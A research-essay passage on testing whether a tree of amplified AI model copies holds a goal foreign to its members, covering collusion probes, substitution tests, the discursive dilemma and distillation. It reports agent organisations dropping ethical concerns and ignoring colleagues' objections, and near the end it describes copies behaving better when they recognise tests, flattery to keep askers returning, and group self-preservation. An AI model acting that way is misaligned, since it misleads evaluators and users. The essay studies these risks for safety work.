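The tester could probe every member and combine the readings. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) did this for groups in which some agents were secretly cooperating, and found that no single way of combining the readings worked best everywhere. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) showed that such probes mostly detect whether an agent has been told to collude, rather than whether it has decided to. This is a serious problem for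 finding a foreign goal, because such a goal comes with no instruction.

One great advantage of messages is that a tester can edit them. When Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of their model's activations, its moves changed only if they altered all the layers at once. They could read information from the activations but couldn't show that the model used it. In a tree, a tester can directly check whether a report matters by replacing "lease" with "sale" in it and rerunning the member above it.

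Reading the messages isn't always enough, though. In one of the settings Rose and colleagues studied, agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 episodes of collusion. A report may also influence the next member through its tone or emphasis. The tester can check for this by cutting each report down to only the name of an option. If the tree's preference changes, the longer reports were conveying more than a choice of option.

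Jørgensen and colleagues propose applying their framework to any group of language models that interact through direct messages, shared memory or a shared environment, to ask whether a collective agent is present and what it appears to be optimising. They leave the practical details open, and the number of experiments could be an obstacle. Their voting simulation needed 1,000 interventions to learn the translation from citizens to countries. The same number of interventions on the example tree, with six root answers for each, would take about 2.2 million calls. The example tree needs far fewer because its translation is a known formula with one unknown, the copies' lean. Nobody has such a formula for a tree that splits up questions and combines written answers.

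## Telling a goal foreign to the members from one they share

Even if the tests favour describing a tree as one agent that keeps the city's options open, the tester still doesn't know where that goal came from. Retraining the copies should remove the goal if they have it themselves, but might change nothing if it comes from the way the tree combines their answers. To find out, the tester can replace one part of the tree at a time and see whether the goal remains. This procedure and its calculations are new, although researchers have made similar replacements in groups of language-model agents.

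### Five possible sources

| Source of the goal | What to replace | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The members share it | The copies, with a model that lacks it | The preference disappears. Before the change, one copy alone shows it about as strongly as the tree |
| The tree magnifies a weak lean | The vote, with one report passed up at random | The preference shrinks to the copies' own lean |
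| The combining rule creates it | The rule, keeping the same copies | The preference disappears, though it survives a change of copies |
| The question carries it | The wording | The preference changes with the wording |
| Training selected for it | The model, with one from before that training | The preference disappears |

In the example tree, the root's preference for the reversible option disappears if the copies no longer lean toward that option, and reverses if they lean the other way. If we keep the original copies but have each higher member pass on one of its three reports at random instead of voting, the root recommends the reversible option 60 percent of the time, the same rate as a single copy. The root's preference therefore gets its direction from the copies and its strength from voting. Since reversibility predicts each copy's answers slightly better than chance, the root's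 preference is a magnified form of one the members share, not a foreign one.

In a deeper tree, the copies' lean could be too small to find. Each round of voting multiplies a very slight lean by about 1.5, so 15 rounds would turn a 50.1 percent preference at the bottom into 86 percent at the root. Detecting that lean in a single copy would take almost two million answers, so a tester who collected a few thousand would miss it and might wrongly call the goal foreign. It would be easier to retrain the copies to lean slightly the other way, say to 49 percent, and see whether the root's preference reverses.

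A combining rule can create a preference that the bottom copies lack. Suppose the bottom copies favour neither option, but every higher member follows a seemingly cautious rule and recommends the reversible option if any of its three reports does. The root then recommends the permanent option only if all 243 bottom copies do, which practically never happens, even if each copy favours the reversible option only a tenth of the time. This goal is foreign to the bottom copies, but the higher members share it. Given three reports chosen by coin toss, a higher member would still recommend the reversible option 87.5 percent of the time.

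A question can convey a preference without stating outright that, for example, the council values flexibility. In a real tree, the members write most of the questions. If the root asks what could go wrong with a sale but never asks about a lease, unbiased copies will return a list of objections to selling. The tester should therefore also swap the two options in the questions that members sent one another and rerun the copies that answered them.

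Training is harder to test because an untrained model may lack a preference only for want of the ability to tell which option is reversible. A better comparison is a model from an earlier round of amplification, or one trained in the same way but rewarded for permanent choices.

A goal can also depend on several of these sources at once. Suppose training on final results has left the shared model with two habits. Copies at the bottom recommend each option half the time, but they add the phrase "on balance" to one in five of their reports favouring the reversible option and never to reports favouring the other. Higher members follow any report that contains the phrase and repeat the phrase in their own reports. If no report contains it, they go with the majority.

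This tree recommends the reversible option almost every time, because at least one of the 243 reports nearly always contains the phrase. A bottom copy's recommendations show no preference for reversible options, and neither do a higher member's when the tester attaches the phrase to options at random. If the copies add the phrase to whichever option the city can undo, the tree also switches its recommendation when a change in the law makes a different option reversible. The tree then has, in the behavioural sense, a goal foreign to its members.

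Replacing either the bottom copies or the higher members with an untrained model removes the preference. Someone who tried only one of these changes would attribute the preference to the level they replaced, when it depends on both. The tester should run all four combinations of old and new members at the two levels, and also cut each report down to the name of an option, which would immediately expose this habit.

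### Three members and two premises

A combining rule can also lead a group to a conclusion that most members reject, even without any hidden habits. List (2001), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, gives the example of three judges deciding whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law requires them to find the defendant liable if and only if the contract was valid and the defendant broke it. A majority can accept each premise even though two of the three judges reject the conclusion. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that this *discursive dilemma* can affect any group that bases its judgements on reasons.

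The same thing can happen with the bus depot. Suppose all three members agree that the city should lease out the depot if the city will need the site again and the rent will cover the upkeep, and sell it otherwise.

| Member | Will the city need the site? | Will rent cover upkeep? | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Lease |
| B | Yes | No | Sell |
| C | No | Yes | Sell |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Sell |

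Each member's judgements are consistent, but the majority's are not. The group recommends a lease if the members vote on the two premises and draw the conclusion from the results, but a sale if they vote only on the conclusion. Amplification resembles voting on the premises, because it splits a question into parts and works out an answer from the replies.

The dilemma arises whenever a majority accepts each premise but fewer than half accept both. List calculates that if all four combinations of judgements are equally likely, it occurs 9.4 percent of the time with three judges and about 25 percent of the time in very large groups. If both premises are true and each judge assesses them independently, the dilemma becomes almost certain as the group grows when each judge has a 50 to 70.7 percent chance of being right about each premise, and very unlikely when that chance is higher.

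Suppose the copies in the example tree are right about each premise 60 percent of the time, and both premises are true. A single copy accepts both, and so recommends a lease, 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6). If the tree votes on that recommendation through five levels, the root recommends a lease only 0.4 percent of the time. If the same copies, with the same evidence, instead vote on each premise separately, the tree accepts each premise 97 percent of the time and recommends a lease 94 percent of the time.

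Here the judgement that most copies reject is correct, so their rejection isn't a sign that something has gone wrong. But when one of the premises is false, voting on premises would lead the tree to wrongly recommend a lease about 3 percent of the time, whereas voting on the conclusion would almost never produce that mistake.

More premises make such disagreements more common. With ten premises, most copies would accept a conclusion that depended on all ten only if copies were right about each premise more than 93 percent of the time. A tree that splits a hard question into many parts could therefore often reach answers that its members would reject if each were asked the whole question alone.

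### When copies disagree in the right way

Copies of one model can reproduce the dilemma if they see different evidence, although copies that receive the same prompt and answer without randomness will all make the same judgements. Suppose A reads the latest city plan and the latest rent estimates, B reads the latest plan with older and lower estimates, and C reads an older plan with the latest estimates. All three reason in the same way, but their judgements are still those in the table above.

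The dilemma arises only if different copies doubt different premises. If B's documents cast doubt on both premises and C's on neither, the majority would accept both premises and the conclusion. The dilemma also can't arise if more than three quarters of the copies accept each premise, because more than half must then accept both. Randomness in the copies' answers can also produce the dilemma, but the pattern will change when the tester runs the same question again.

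To check whether the disagreement comes from differences in evidence, the tester can give every copy all the documents. If the copies then agree with one another and with the tree, what each had read explains the earlier disagreement, and the tester need not suppose a goal.

Even a lasting disagreement would show only that the tree has a foreign judgement, not that it has a foreign goal. The tree recommends a lease because a lease is the option that depends on both premises. Suppose another set of questions asks whether to sell a building, which the city should do only if the buyer is reliable and the site is no longer needed. If both premises are true, the same tree will recommend a sale 94 percent of the time. Over an equal mix of the two kinds of question, it would choose the reversible option half the time and score 0 for reversibility. Its recommendations also wouldn't change if a law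 made leases binding, since neither premise concerns whether the city can reverse its decision.

A biased set of questions can make a tree look very much as if it has a goal foreign to its members. If the asker always used the form in which a lease depends on both premises, an ordinary record would show the tree choosing reversible options 94 percent of the time and its copies choosing them only 36 percent of the time.

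### What would turn judgements into a goal

Pettit and List's criteria for group agents help to show what is missing. As Lewis-Martin (2022) summarises them in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, an agent needs *representational states*, which describe how things are, and *motivational states*, which set what it pursues. It must be able to process both and act on its surroundings accordingly. A group agent must also survive changes of membership and be identifiable over time by how its beliefs and desires develop.

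In the tree that votes on premises, the verdicts on whether the city will need the site and whether rent will cover upkeep are something like representational states, but the tree has no obvious motivational state. The original example tree has a steady preference, but nothing in it develops because it starts over with every question. A tree that kept a record of its past recommendations and had to stay consistent with them would come closer.

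The membership criterion works well as a substitution test. Lewis-Martin points out that little fundamentally changed at Apple when Steve Jobs died, because the company did not depend on one person. The example tree passes a mild version of this test. If half the bottom copies, chosen afresh for each question, were replaced with copies that have no lean, the root would still recommend the reversible option 83 percent of the time. But the preference disappears if all the copies are replaced this way. In the tree whose dispatcher chooses the copies' prompts, the goal could survive the replacement of every copy, as long as the new copies also followed the prompts.

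Lewis-Martin sets a stricter condition, that the processes making up an agent must actively produce and sustain it. A tree that other people start, pay for and switch off would probably fail this condition, though it would come closer if it shaped its advice to bring the asker back and so kept itself in use. The condition seems stricter than necessary for predicting what the tree will recommend.

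*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also judges a group's goals by what they help to predict, but it separates emergent goals from emergent capabilities. In its example of a termite colony, a single termite may lack both the ability to build a mound and the goal of building one. The distinction matters for a tree of copies because amplification is supposed to produce abilities that no member has, so finding such abilities is no evidence that the tree has a goal foreign to its members.

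It also distinguishes emergence from accumulation, and the example tree is closer to accumulation, because 243 small leans add up to a large one. Its imagined group of moderation bots on a social network is a better candidate for emergence. Each bot only tries to increase engagement or filter out unpopular content, but together they steadily shift users' political views. In 2025, the paper reported no known case of collective agency among advanced AI agents such as those built on language models.

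### Whether anything in the tree can be foreign

One might object that any goal a tree has must really belong to its members, because the tree's answer is determined by what every member does and how their answers combine.

The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* accepts that a group's objectives *supervene* on those of its members, meaning that the group's objectives couldn't change unless something about the members changed. The two sets of objectives can still be quite different in content. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of a market, which people may reasonably treat as a unit although its buyers and sellers want different things. In the depot case, the copies' judgements completely determine the tree's recommendation to lease, even though most of the copies would recommend selling.

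This gap also does not show that a group's goals are hard to predict from facts about its members. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) criticises List and Pettit for inferring that facts about group agents cannot readily be reduced to, or predicted from, facts about their members. They infer this from cases where a group believes something that few of its members believe. The depot calculation supports the criticism, because it predicts a 94 percent rate of leases from only the copies' accuracy and the combining rule. A foreign goal could be equally predictable even though no member has it.

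The objection is stronger when the members also do the combining, as they do in amplification. In the tree with the telltale phrase, one set of parameters contains both the habit of writing the phrase and the habit of following it. The goal therefore seems foreign to each member's behaviour but not to the model they share. Retraining that model could remove the goal, even though no single answer reveals one.

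### What a foreign goal would do to the case for amplification

If a tree of well-intentioned copies had a harmful goal foreign to its members, it would be a counterexample to the claim that amplification preserves intent, and the induction behind the safety argument would fail at that round of amplification. Other trees might still preserve intent, and a tester might repair this one by changing how the tree combines its copies' answers.

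The other sources undermine different parts of the argument. If the copies already share a harmful goal, then the starting model was never aligned, and amplification only preserved the problem. A magnified lean is harder for the argument to handle, because copies that are very nearly aligned can make up a tree that isn't. The argument then holds only if the copies' remaining errors are small and don't consistently point in one direction. If the goal comes from the question, an aligned tree may just be doing what it was asked, unless the members added the slant themselves.

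Distillation can hide evidence that a goal was foreign to the members. When a new model learns to imitate a tree that recommends reversible options 97 percent of the time, it learns to recommend them about as often by itself. A tester in the next round would find the preference in every copy and conclude that the members share it, even if it was foreign to the previous round's copies. Testers should keep the model from each round and compare the tree with the copies it was built from.

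Intent can also be lost without a new goal replacing it. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same twelve tasks to a single language-model agent and to an organisation of agents running the same model. In ten tasks, the agents wrote business proposals in situations based on real cases of corporate wrongdoing. In the other two, they wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

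With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations' proposals scored 0.55 higher than single agents' for business value and 0.48 lower for ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more often, but that explained only about a fifth of the difference in ethics. Human raters also judged the organisations' proposals less ethical.

The transcripts suggest why. Managers split up the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended to drop any concern that their instructions didn't mention. Some agents raised ethical objections by email, but their colleagues ignored the objections and then stopped writing to those agents. A tree of copies also gives its members narrow questions, so it could lose concerns that the questions leave out. The organisations lost a constraint that a single agent would have kept, but business success wasn't a foreign goal, because the task had asked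 for it.

Shen and colleagues also made two of the substitutions a tester would want. Rearranging the agents made little difference across 90 sampled organisations, while changing the model to Claude Opus 4.5 made a much larger difference, though not in every case.

| Task | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
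| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

On the news task, the newer model improved the single agent and the organisation by the same amount, so the organisation remained just as far behind. Better members can therefore improve a group without closing this gap.

These results are evidence against assuming that intent survives when copies work together, but they don't refute the induction, which starts from aligned copies. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews this and several similar studies, and notes that none established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. One of the others found that, with the same models and prompts, changing the order in which agents interact can substantially alter a group's decision. In a tree, a similar effect would suggest that the combining rule caused the change.

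### Why finding no foreign goal is weak evidence

A test that finds no foreign goal rules out only goals that would have shown up in the variables recorded and the situations chosen. For instance, a tree that used flattery to bring the asker back could look neutral in a record of the city's choices. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that agents might come to rely on one another so heavily that the group acts to preserve itself, though no single agent would. Questions about bus depots would be unlikely to reveal such behavior.

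Even with the right variables, a test can miss a goal that affects answers only in rare situations. If a goal affects one question in a thousand, a random sample of 300 questions has about a 74 percent chance of including none that it affects. A 95 percent chance of including at least one requires about 3,000 questions, and a single odd answer would be easy to dismiss as noise. It works better to write questions where the suspected goal would make a large difference, such as whether the city should replace the tree with a cheaper service, but this is possible only for goals somebody has thought of.

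The starting conditions can matter too. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, groups turned against their model's usual opinion when enough agents held the opposite one at the start. A tester who began every run with an even split would have missed this. The equivalent test for a tree whose higher members are language models is to start some runs with reports that mostly favor one side.

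Copies may also behave better when they recognise a test. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* describes an experiment in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. If copies in a tree behave similarly, the tests will understate any goal the tree has in ordinary use.

Finally, a tree can match its members because both score poorly on ethics. Shen and colleagues found no general gap between single agents and organisations built on GPT-4.1, but the single agents' ethics scores were already low.
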